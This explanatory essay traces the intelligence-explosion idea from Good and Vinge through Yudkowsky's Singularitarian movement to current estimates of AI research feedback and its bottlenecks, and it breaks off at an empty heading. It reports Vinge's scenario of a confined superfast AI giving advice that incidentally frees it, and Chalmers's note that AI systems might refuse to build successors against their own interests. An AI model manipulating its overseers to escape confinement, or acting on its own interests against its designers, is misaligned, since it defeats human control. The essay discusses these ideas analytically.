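# Whether an intelligence explosion requires a commitment to pursue it

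## What is an intelligence explosion, and what would it mean to be committed to one?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence, driven by AI systems that design better AI systems, so that years of progress take months or less. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965, and for decades it was discussed mostly outside universities, in popular books and on internet forums. It is now a practical concern because AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) judge on preliminary evidence that this could happen, and they want governments to prepare.

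Some people who take the prospect of an intelligence explosion seriously work towards one, some want to prevent it, and others want only to be prepared. Yet discussions of the subject tend to treat expecting an explosion and wanting one as the same attitude. For example, *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, defines a "Singularitarian" as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence and works to that end. But according to the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, other writers have used the word for anyone who predicts a singularity.

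### Good's argument

Good had worked beside Alan Turing as a wartime code breaker at Bletchley Park, where he helped to build some of the first electronic computers. His argument, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), needs one definition and very few steps. An ultraintelligent machine is a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Then:

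1. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine therefore surpasses people at designing machines.
3. People designed this machine, and it designs better than people do, so it can design a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine surpasses its maker as a designer, and the step repeats.

The philosopher David Chalmers turned this into a formal argument in *The Singularity* (2010). The argument moves from human-level AI to AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and then to superintelligence, which for Chalmers is as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, instead defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms large organisations of people. Both definitions describe AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every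 intellectual task. The step to superintelligence relies on Good's reasoning. If the first machine to surpass humanity does so by some margin, and every machine can build a successor that surpasses it by at least the same margin, then enough repetitions will reach superintelligence.

The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that more intelligence always brings proportionately more ability to design intelligence. This may be false. If a 10 per cent gain in one generation yields only 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the total improvement approaches about 21 per cent and there is no explosion. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the hypothesis rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that Chalmers's defence fails to overcome this objection. Researchers now try to settle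 the question by measuring a number called r, which is above 1 when a growing AI workforce outpaces diminishing returns.

Good wrote that the machine *could* design better machines and that an explosion *would* then follow, but the explosion also depends on someone using that ability. Chalmers expects the sequence only if every machine in turn does what it is capable of, so he attaches "absent defeaters" to each premise to allow for disasters, active prevention, and agents who do not care to build the next machine.

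The argument also has no premise about whether the outcome is desirable. Good stated his views on that separately. He held that human survival depended on building the machine early, though he later changed his mind. In his most famous sentence, he called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Most quotations leave out this condition, as the film-maker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*.

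### The loop as researchers now describe it

In recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's argument, an AI system improves itself or builds a successor, which then does the same, but better. Researchers define the term differently. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for any case in which AI helps to build better AI, even if humans still do almost all the work or the gains soon fade. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Recursive self-improvement has already begun in Ord's sense, since Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. It has not yet begun in Anthropic's sense, because people there still choose which problems to work on.

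Chan and colleagues focus on a software-driven intelligence explosion, one that comes from better algorithms, data and code without waiting for new chips. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they enlarge the effective workforce of the company that owns them. That larger workforce builds still better systems, which enlarge it further. Software suits this loop because a company can put an improved system to work on research almost at once, whereas new hardware depends on years of manufacturing and construction. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

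Improvements in software alone may not be enough for an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a software explosion from an "AI-technology" explosion, which also needs AI-driven advances in chip technology, and from a "full-stack" explosion, which needs AI to speed up chip production as well. Ord has a different reservation, which is that many mathematical models of an intelligence explosion track how efficiently AI of a fixed, human-like quality runs, so the explosion they describe is in the quantity of labour. Ord takes this as a lower bound, since AI systems could also research how to make themselves more intelligent, but notes that nobody has yet properly modelled that.

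Definitions of an intelligence explosion differ on whether it must sustain itself. Chan and colleagues define it by speed. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and gave them a definition that also requires the process, past a certain point, to sustain itself and no longer need human intervention. People might direct an explosion from beginning to end if it is only very fast progress, but if it must also sustain itself, human intentions can be necessary for the early part at most.

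### The word "singularity"

Many writers call all this "the singularity", but they mean different things by it. In a short essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Yudkowsky sorted the uses into three schools. The first, which he associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technology feeds on itself and accelerates along smooth curves, so forecasters can date its milestones. The second, from the novelist Vernor Vinge, holds that nobody can predict what minds smarter than ours will do. The third is Good's intelligence explosion. These ideas support one another in their modest forms but contradict one another in their strong forms. Anyone who extends today's curves to 2099 is predicting what Vinge's school considers unpredictable, and is also assuming that Good's feedback loop will not change the curves.

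Mathematicians use the term in a stricter sense. A quantity whose growth rate is proportional to its size grows exponentially and remains finite on every future date. If the growth rate is instead proportional to the square of its size, the quantity reaches infinity on a finite date. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and would reach infinity after one year stands at 2 after half a year, at 10 after nine-tenths of a year and at 100 after ninety-nine hundredths. This growth is called hyperbolic, and the date at which the quantity would reach infinity is the singularity. Chalmers describes a version from the 1980s and 1990s that needs only faster computers. If computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and AI systems running on those computers do the designing, then the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely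 many doublings fit into four years.

Ord shows that growth can outrun every exponential without ever reaching a mathematical singularity, which requires the time for one trip round the loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. Physical limits would take effect well before infinity, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects otherwise. An explosion in Good's sense therefore does not depend on a mathematical singularity.

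Public usage in 2026 has been looser still. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity", two months after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity only in its foothills. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. Jack Clark's *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026) quoted Vinge and used the word for scientific and technical progress so fast that humans struggle to keep up. None of these statements amounts to saying that a self-sustaining loop is running.

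### Possible, likely, good, and worth working for

A person can make four separate claims about an intelligence explosion:

- **It is possible.** "AI systems that do AI research could set off a runaway." Chan and colleagues defend this much.
- **It is likely.** "AI research will probably run away within ten years." Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, comes close. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported his estimate of a better than 60 per cent chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. That is one turn of the loop, though, and later turns might not come any faster.
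- **It would be good.** "Humanity would be far better off after an explosion." Altman's prediction that the singularity will be "hugely positive, awesome for the world", which IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity* quoted, is a claim of this kind.
- **One should work to bring it about.** "I ought to spend my career making it happen." A Singularitarian in Yudkowsky's sense accepts this and acts on it.

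Claiming that an intelligence explosion is likely is a forecast, claiming that it would be good is an endorsement, and acting to bring it about is a commitment. The forecast implies that an explosion is possible, but none of the three implies either of the others.

Chan and colleagues propose that governments demand information from AI companies, develop ways to "steer and constrain" an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for its effects. Someone who accepts only that an explosion is possible could support all of these measures because the stakes are extreme, without wanting one to happen.

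Forecasting an intelligence explosion does not create a duty to pursue one, just as expecting an earthquake gives a seismologist no reason to cause it. Good's earliest version of the idea, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), was much the same kind of forecast. Good wrote that an "explosion" will clearly occur once a machine can design a better machine, and that the result may be Utopia or the extermination of the human race. Ord works out the mathematics of the most explosive cases, but also warns that recursive self-improvement could speed up the creation of risks more than their reduction, and lists restrictions that might be warranted, from monitoring to enforced pauses.

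Endorsing an intelligence explosion looks closer to being committed to one, since someone who thinks an outcome is good normally has some reason to favour it. But the two are still separate. Most endorsements, like Good's, are conditional on people keeping control of the machines. Someone who holds that view but doubts that anyone can meet the condition has a reason to avoid the work or oppose it. Others may think the outcome good but the timing bad, or object to a few companies taking the risk on everybody's behalf. And someone who accepts the whole case may still choose other work, just as people who want a cure for malaria need not all become malaria researchers.

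Someone can also be committed to an intelligence explosion without believing that it is likely or desirable. One researcher may pursue it as a long shot. Another may dread it but try to trigger it first because they believe a rival will do so anyway.

### Two readings of one question

"Does an intelligence explosion require a commitment to pursue it?" can mean two things. On the logical reading, the question is whether a person who expects an explosion must, to be consistent, favour it or work for it. On the causal reading, the question is whether an explosion could happen if no person or organisation had made it their goal.

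The two questions concern different people, so an answer to one tells us nothing about the other. Suppose an explosion can happen only if some company sets out to cause it. An observer who sees a company doing so may confidently forecast an explosion without wanting to take part in it. The forecast then depends on the company's commitment, not the observer's.

On the causal reading, we also need to distinguish aiming at an explosion from aiming at something that may produce one. A company might automate its research for profit, for a lead over its rivals, or to cure diseases sooner. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work that AI takes over, partly because automating it would bring a major competitive edge, and a company can want that edge without having any view about explosions. Some of the people involved may foresee an explosion and accept it as a side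 effect, while others may never think of it. Their choices matter either way. Anthropic writes that recursive self-improvement is "not inevitable", and that what happens next depends on whether the trend continues and on what people choose to do if it does.

The table below sorts positions by forecast and by deliberate stance. Pursuing an explosion means acting in order to bring it about. Refusing means declining to do so, and often trying to stop others. Preparing means getting ready for one without trying to cause it. The table leaves out a company that automates its research purely for profit and has never considered an explosion, even if it does a lot to bring one about.

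| | Pursue | Refuse | Prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expects an explosion** | Builds AI that can build better AI, in order to reach the explosion first or to shape it | Thinks it is coming unless people stop it, so stays out of the work or campaigns for a halt | Works on oversight, safeguards and emergency plans for an event that others may cause |
| **Doubts an explosion** | Tries anyway, because the prize would be enormous if the doubt proved wrong | Thinks success improbable and the attempt reckless all the same | Wants measurement and contingency plans as insurance against being wrong |

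## How did the forecast and the commitment come to be joined, and who pulled them apart?

Good joined the forecast and the commitment in the paper that made the idea famous. It opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", which endorses building the machine and treats it as urgent. Separately and more cautiously, he forecast that somebody would more probably than not build one within the twentieth century. The opening sentence also rests on his belief that people faced dangers human intelligence alone could not deal with.

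Barrat, who talked to Good's friends after he died, suggests that Good had the nuclear arms race, pollution and war in mind, and that he had seen a computer rescue a country during his code-breaking years. Good was much more tentative about what the machines would do than his famous opening sentence suggests. He wrote that they would cause social problems but "might also be able to solve them", along with problems caused by microbes and humans. In a 1962 book chapter he had named two such problems, predicting that the machines would cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and unemployment by designing cheap robots. They would therefore have to offer good political and economic advice just to make up for their own existence.

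Good also did some of the work of designing an ultraintelligent machine. He believed it would take a better understanding of the human brain, and he devoted much of the paper to a theory of how groups of neurons hold meaning and memory. He also answered the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had remarked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but thought an ultraintelligent one could probably be built for about twice the price.

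So the forecast, the endorsement and a contribution to the project all appear in one paper. Later writers soon separated them by mostly quoting the explosion argument and leaving out the opening sentence.

In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a short biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. Leslie Pendleton, his longtime assistant and friend, later gave Barrat a copy. In it Good said that he had written his paper's opening sentence during the Cold War and now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought that international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

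Good kept the forecast after this change of heart and even strengthened it, from "more probable than not" to something that nobody could prevent. He reversed only his view of the outcome, and he no longer offered advice about what to do. Someone who expects extinction and thinks competition makes it unavoidable has no reason to hurry or to campaign for a halt. The note is only a few sentences long and gives no argument for expecting extinction, so it is good evidence that he changed his mind but poor evidence of why.

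### Vinge's avalanche

Five years before Good's note, Vernor Vinge had reached a similar position and asked what people should do about it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a novelist, wrote the essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored.

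Vinge accepted that the singularity might never come. Some philosophers and scientists had argued that machines could not have minds at all. Others suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than most estimates assumed. If so, the computers of 1992 might have been ten billion times less powerful than a brain. Hardware would then stop improving before it caught up, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it.

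Vinge did not accept that people could decide against the Singularity. He wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government in the world understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". This reasonably describes what happens to a country that abstains alone. But Vinge does not explain why governments that all feared the same thing could not agree to stop together, and the only ban he mentions comes from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*.

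Vinge was also more frightened than Good had been in 1965. He thought Good had described the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He argued that such a machine would not be a human tool "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining such machines or binding them with rules. Vinge replied that a mind thinking a million times faster than the people confining it would have years of its own time to come up with helpful advice that would incidentally free it. He also argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that competition would favour the rivals. He thought human extinction was possible, and was not sure it was the worst possible outcome.

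Unlike Good, who later despaired, Vinge wrote that "we are the initiators". He argued that small things trigger even the largest avalanche, and that people remain free to set initial conditions that make the outcome less bad. He therefore recommended work on "intelligence amplification", or raising human intelligence with the help of computers. His suggestions included teams of people and computers at chess tournaments, better software for groups, and eventually direct links to the brain. He said these projects would also advance people towards the Singularity, by another path. He had hoped to find that this path was clearly safer, but admitted that he had not. He said only that it might give people more options.

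Good had endorsed the machine in 1965 because he thought people needed it. Vinge offered a reason to take part that doesn't require enthusiasm for the result. If nobody can stop an intelligence explosion, a person who cares how it turns out should help choose how it starts. Many people who accepted the forecast have since joined the work for this reason. But whether anyone can stop it is a political question, and the argument that machines can design better machines does not show that nobody can.

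### From believer to activist

According to LessWrong's wiki page *Singularitarianism*, Mark Plus coined the word "singularitarian" in 1991 to mean a person who believes the concept of a singularity. Plus belonged to the Extropians, a circle of technological optimists with strong individualist leanings. By his definition, a singularitarian could want the event, dread it or have no opinion.

By the late 1990s, at least one writer on the Extropians' mailing list had separated the commitment from any forecast of a good result. In the message *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, the writer accepts that the reward for all their service may be a painful death for themselves, those they love and the whole human race. The writer says the power of "the Singularitarian philosophy" is that it offers an acceptable course of action even then, and that "it really doesn't matter what the relative probabilities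 are".

Yudkowsky then deliberately changed the definition. The old one described a person who "advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity in human history", which amounts to promoting a forecast. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, which he dated 1 January 2000 and revised in April 2001, he defined a Singularitarian as "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". Merely believing that a Singularity was possible or probable was no longer enough.

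Yudkowsky called this the principle of Activism and gave rough figures for how far people satisfy it: 25 per cent for someone who helps when a chance happens to come along, 50 per cent for someone who looks for chances to help, and 80 per cent for someone who makes plans and creates the chances. He admitted that many Singularitarians were less active than they would like, and that their activism might for now consist of waiting for something to do, but he still required the will to act.

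Under this definition, a Singularitarian has to work toward the Singularity, not just expect it, but does not have to be enthusiastic about it. They might see it as a means to something else, help out of curiosity, or think it merely better than the alternatives and "not something to sing hosannas about".

The definition also included a principle Yudkowsky called Globalism, which required a Singularitarian to be willing to share whatever fate the majority met. He compared the term to "libertarian", which nobody applies to a person who wants liberty only for themselves. Somebody who hopes to be the first uploaded mind and leave the rest of humanity behind is trying to cause a Singularity but is not a Singularitarian. Yudkowsky allowed that a Singularitarian could even believe that the Singularity would exterminate humanity, provided they expected it to exterminate them too.

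Yudkowsky also took a position on inevitability while insisting that the Singularity is a natural event with nothing mystical about it. Some people might think it the destined future of humanity for moral reasons, he wrote, but it is "a possible outcome for causal ones". They were welcome to the belief so long as they kept quiet about it. He called an event natural if it happens because people make it happen, and destiny if it will happen regardless of what anyone does. The Singularity was natural, "and that's why we're trying to make it happen via technology".

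This is a sensible view for an activist, since nobody needs to work for an event that will arrive whatever people do. It also bears directly on the causal reading of the question, because in the movement's founding text the Singularity is something people have to cause.

### Why fastest seemed safest

Nothing so far explains why someone who merely expects a Singularity ought to become a Singularitarian. Yudkowsky gave the reasons in a second group of principles, which he called descriptive. They recorded what he thought most Singularitarians believed, and someone could reject any of them and still be called a Singularitarian.

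Yudkowsky hoped the Singularity might bring apotheosis, meaning endless life and unlimited growth in mind and character for every human being. He contrasted this with the 150,000 people who die every day, and wrote that he could bear to think about cruelty, poverty and death because he was working to end all of them. He conceded that the hope might be unattainable, since superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of humanity and might break people up for their atoms.

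The principle of Solidarity contains the argument that ties the forecast most tightly to the commitment:

1. If humanity survives for another thousand years, somebody will create greater-than-human intelligence sooner or later, whatever safeguards exist.
2. Another technology may destroy humanity first. Yudkowsky's leading candidate was a war with nanotechnology, which would let people build machines and weapons out of individual molecules.
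3. People therefore cannot avoid both the superweapon and the superintelligence, and "can only choose which will come first".
4. An intelligence can have a conscience and a weapon cannot, so the superintelligence should come first.
5. Delay would leave the same choice to a later generation and condemn many people now alive to die of old age. The coercion it required would also push the work into secret, probably into the hands of rogue states or terrorists.

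He concluded that humanity's best chance of survival was to create the Singularity as fast as possible. He added that even if people somehow knew that any superintelligence would exterminate them, creating the Singularity might still be a goal everyone could share, because dying while creating something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnology war.

Two of these steps are weaker than they look. Step 4 is that an intelligence *can* have a conscience, but the conclusion follows only if the first one probably will. Step 5 holds only if people would learn nothing useful in the meantime. If researchers could use the extra years to learn how to give a machine a conscience, the later generation would face a better choice than the present one. Yudkowsky changed his mind because of this point.

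Yudkowsky's principle of nonsuppression ruled out the obvious alternative of banning or regulating dangerous technologies. He opposed this even for nanotechnology, although he believed its development would inevitably lead to a very short war across the whole planet. He argued that for every enthusiast who loves AI and fears nanotechnology there is probably another who feels the opposite, and that if each tried to suppress the other's work, both would lose to people with less foresight. He also thought that a ban in the industrial democracies would hand the technology to rogue states, and that a campaign against nanotechnology would teach legislators to regulate AI as well. And he did not trust himself, or anyone else of human-level intelligence, to know which technologies humanity could do without. He did, however, favour stopping the *spread* of dangerous technologies, as governments do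 with nuclear weapons, and he thought it fair to oppose a project that moved against one's own.

Under Solidarity and Nonsuppression together, a person frightened of a dangerous technology may not try to stop it, so their only option is to outrun it with AI.

Gordon Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ*, an introduction he edited for newcomers, kept Yudkowsky's distinction between believing in the Singularity and working for it. But to the question of why anyone should care, Worley answered that the Singularity was going to happen. Singularitarians regarded it as inevitable, he wrote, and therefore focused on making it safe. He thought the chance of disaster was high if anyone built the necessary AI at the time of writing. He still opposed delay, because he thought research that brought the Singularity closer would also make it safer. He advised readers who were frightened by the prospect to help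 develop safe versions of the technologies instead of trying to block the work.

Yudkowsky had written that the outcome was merely possible and that people needed to bring it about, while Worley now told newcomers that it was inevitable. Both called on people to join in. In 2000 the movement had a definition that separated the forecast from the commitment, but it also had arguments that led from one to the other.

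### "I had to stop"

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins, to speed up the development of AI. In September 2008 he published a series of blog posts about his beliefs in those years and how he came to abandon them. The posts describe how he kept the same plan while his reasons for it changed.

Yudkowsky's original reason was moral optimism. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), he recalls arguing in 1997 that a superintelligence would be moral, and blames the error on a "mysterious view of morality". If greater intelligence brought greater goodness, nobody would need to worry about what kind of superintelligence came first. So until 2000 his strategy was to get any kind as soon as possible, preferably by trying every approach at once.

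The second reason was nanotechnology. According to Yudkowsky's *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), in 1997 or 1998 he heard fellow enthusiasts claim that defences against nanotechnology would be easy to build. He thought this foolish, and during the argument he noticed for the first time that the survival of intelligent life was at risk. Without rethinking his plans, he decided that people had to run "full steam ahead" on AI to have it before nanotechnology. This was what he had already planned to do, "but now, with a different reason".

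The argument for Solidarity came after its conclusion, according to its author. That does not make the argument wrong, since people sometimes find good reasons for what they already believe. But it means that he did not start working on a Singularity because he expected one or feared what might come before it. He was already committed when the forecast of a nanotechnology war gave him a new justification.

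A third shift came shortly after Yudkowsky founded the Institute, when he began to work on "friendly AI", meaning AI designed to be benevolent and to remain so. The Institute set out the idea in his *Creating Friendly AI*, which runs to nearly three hundred pages. By his later account, he first treated this work as a contingency plan in the unlikely case that life had no objective meaning for a superintelligence to find. He dropped a 1999 proposal for an open-source crash programme, but otherwise he kept repeating the familiar arguments against government control of technology, and the Institute still meant to start writing code as soon as it could afford to.

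Yudkowsky separated the forecast from the commitment in 2002 because he had come to a new understanding of what intelligence is. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and he was also trying to write a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forced events towards a particular outcome. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he explains that the three cases together gave him the general notion of an optimisation process, something that squeezes the future into a narrow range of possibilities. A mind of this sort has a model that links possible actions to possible outcomes, and a function that ranks the outcomes. With a different function, the same machinery would steer towards a different future, so being good at steering does not make the resulting future good.

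He then realized that the goal system he had designed in 1997 would "pointlessly wipe out the human species". Roughly, it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy that nobody would use. He could see no way to avoid this.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky describes what followed. "I knew I had to stop," he writes, and he had to learn to say that he was not ready to write code and did not know how to build a general AI safely. He lost status by saying so. AI researchers and the public respected people who had code or wanted money to write some, and nobody had a name for someone who meant to build a general AI and was still working out what he did not know.

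Yudkowsky also had to give up the usual reply to proposals to slow down for safety, which he had once made himself, that less careful projects would then get there first. He came to think that AI researchers were frightened of losing to a rival, but that killing everybody by mistake did not feel real to them. He said he "was not being graded on a curve", meaning that being the best available project does not help if even the best one is going to fail.

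Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, commented on the post that anyone who tried to make AI friendly without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He also expected the friendliness problem to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that solved it before building anything was unlikely to win. Another commenter replied that there is no point in building AI sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome. A third suggested that the two efforts might be combined if one group finished the safety work about when another finished the machine. The disagreement over what a careful team can achieve if it does not come first has hardly changed since.

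These posts are a memoir, and Yudkowsky warns in them that he is unsure of the order of events and even of the years. The older documents mostly support his account. In the 2001 revision of *The Singularitarian Principles*, he mentions a time when he was sure that a superintelligence would be super-ethical and marks the belief "probably true", which fits his later description of how he gave up the belief gradually. In December 2004, well before he wrote the memoir, he cited "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences in a message to the SL4 mailing list as something he had once been wrong about.

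In 2002 Yudkowsky gave up the beliefs that any superintelligence would do and that the fastest route was the safest. He still expected machines to improve themselves to superhuman levels, and he still thought a friendly superintelligence would be immensely valuable and worth working for. His forecast was the same when he was racing to build superintelligence and when he stopped, so it cannot have been his reason for either. He now calls for an international ban on building superintelligence.

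### The word loosens again

By the time Yudkowsky told this story, people no longer kept to his careful definition. The inventor Ray Kurzweil titled a chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) "Ich bin ein Singularitarian". For Kurzweil, a singularitarian is someone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on its implications for his or her own life. That definition includes people who have done both and campaign against the Singularity.

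Kurzweil uses the chapter to describe how he thinks technology will improve the world, so a reader could easily assume that understanding the forecast means sharing his enthusiasm. LessWrong lists several other, later uses of "Singularitarian". Some writers have used it for people who influence the Singularity, some for the merging of human minds with technology, and some in something like Mark Plus's original sense. Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that those who kept to the activist meaning should call themselves the "Elder Singularitarians".

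His own organisation gave up the vocabulary. From 2005 the Singularity Institute focused on identifying and managing the risks of advanced AI. In December 2012 it sold its name, web domain and conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded. The next month it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Professional observers shared the confusion. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan recalls that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. That same year, Yudkowsky published his account of why he had stopped.

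## Could an intelligence explosion happen if nobody set out to cause one?

It could if the feedback loop is strong enough, though researchers dispute how strong it is. Yudkowsky wrote in 2000 that a Singularity would happen only because people made it happen, and Vinge wrote in 1993 that it would happen even if every government feared it. Both can be right, because people often cause things they don't intend, as drivers do when they create a traffic jam. An intelligence explosion could likewise result from many decisions that people make for profit, security or convenience.

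### Where decisions enter the argument

Chalmers's 2010 paper gives the clearest account of what could interrupt the process. Because some researchers doubt that intelligence is a single, measurable thing, he restated Good's argument without assuming that it is. He supposed that some ability, G, amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more G can build a successor with proportionately more again. He also supposed that H, an ability people care about, rises whenever G rises far enough. G might be programming, and H might be skill at scientific reasoning. If every system then uses its ability to build the next one, both G and H explode. He summarizes the argument as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity", where "singularity" means an intelligence explosion.

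Under the formula, a system far below human level could in principle start the sequence if it could improve itself, although Chalmers thought it was not obvious that any such system would exist. So people might start an explosion with a machine they did not think especially intelligent.

Manifestation, the step from being able to build a more intelligent system to building one, is the part that depends on choice. Chalmers reasoned that anyone who can do something and wants to enough will do it in reasonably favourable circumstances, so a capable agent that does not build a more intelligent system must lack either favourable circumstances or enough motivation. He called obstacles such as a world war or an energy shortage "situational defeaters". A "motivational defeater" occurs when capable agents do not want to build more intelligent systems or somebody stops them. He therefore concluded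 only that superintelligence will arrive within centuries if no defeater intervenes. Prinz (2013) pointed out in a commentary that the likelihood of superintelligence then depends on the likelihood of defeaters.

Chalmers thought that motivational defeaters were the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion. He saw little reason to believe that evolution had stopped near the upper limit of intelligence, and he expected energy supplies to last for many generations of machines. But people might lose interest as an intelligence explosion drew near, and governments might use laws, money or armies to prevent it. AI systems might also decline to build successors, either because their designers had made them unwilling or because they had worked out that a more intelligent successor would be against their interests.

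Someone who expects an explosion anyway can reply that a single AI system more intelligent than any human will go ahead if it greatly values building still better systems, however reluctant everyone else is. Chalmers accepted that this may be correct if that system comes first. If it comes later, existing systems may be able to control it and stop it.

Chalmers also doubted that prevention could last. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had suggested building an "AI Nanny", a system that would stop anybody from creating more advanced AI until people understood the risks. In a later reply to commentators, Chalmers objected that such a system would be harder to build than an ordinary one of equal intelligence, so more intelligent ordinary systems would probably exist by the time it was ready. A huge coordinated project might avoid this, but he doubted that one was feasible.

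### How strong is the loop?

Researchers now try to measure what Chalmers called self-amplification. Chan and colleagues use a formula that economists developed for the growth of ideas. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of A = E^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at once. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. Once AI systems do all the research, better software also increases research effort, because the same chips can run more AI researchers or more capable ones. If research effort E rises in proportion to the software level A, the growth rate varies with A^(λ−β). Progress therefore accelerates when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when r = λ/β is above 1.

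History gives some information about r. While software improves at a steady pace, r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if software quality grew by 60 per cent a year while effort grew by 40 per cent, r would be 1.5. Chan and colleagues use estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The average λ is 1.40 and the average β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before.

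With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would become ten times faster after about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

These estimates are uncertain, and in two of the three areas the 90 per cent interval includes values below 1, at which progress would fade. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort only roughly, by counting the people who published papers in each area. Computing power also grew rapidly during the years they studied, so they may have credited software with gains that came partly from bigger computers, which would make r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make r too low. On balance the evidence favours an r above 1 at first, though physical limits must eventually bring it below 1.

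### What could slow it

The 17-month figure also leaves out several frictions, including the need for chips to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask how far thinking can substitute for computing power. If it substitutes well, a growing AI workforce can manage with the chips it has, but if the two are complements, a million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips will spend much of their time waiting for results. Chan and colleagues conclude that a software-driven intelligence explosion is not possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments, but methods that work at a small scale sometimes fail at a large one.

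Data may also run short, because the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. Developers increasingly have models learn from their own successful attempts at a problem, which works well where a computer can check the answer. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, optimists therefore expect AI research to be the easy step, since code is checkable and the experts are already at hand. Biology depends on slower and costlier experiments. A data shortage might therefore produce an explosion in programming skill that does not extend to much else, which is a failure of what Chalmers called correlation.

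Alternatively, AI systems might take over most research tasks but not all of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks AI can perform, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of computing power on the tasks it already performs. Efficiency gains alone are eventually limited by the tasks that people still have to do. If AI made nine-tenths of the work instantaneous, the remaining tenth would still limit the project to ten times its old speed. The paper's most robust finding is that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck, since it had lower returns than capability in 80 per cent of simulations. A separate analysis that Chan and colleagues cite found that rapid automation of both hardware and software research could in principle overcome such obstacles, but there is no good data on which tasks will stay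 hard.

Some steps also take time that extra researchers cannot shorten. A large training run, for example, can last three months or more. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the loop the generation time, and argues that very rapid acceleration would probably end when people or machines could no longer shorten it. Developers can avoid some of the delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how much delay this can eliminate.

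Chan and colleagues judge that AI does not yet speed up research enough to trigger an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

### The case that the loop is too weak

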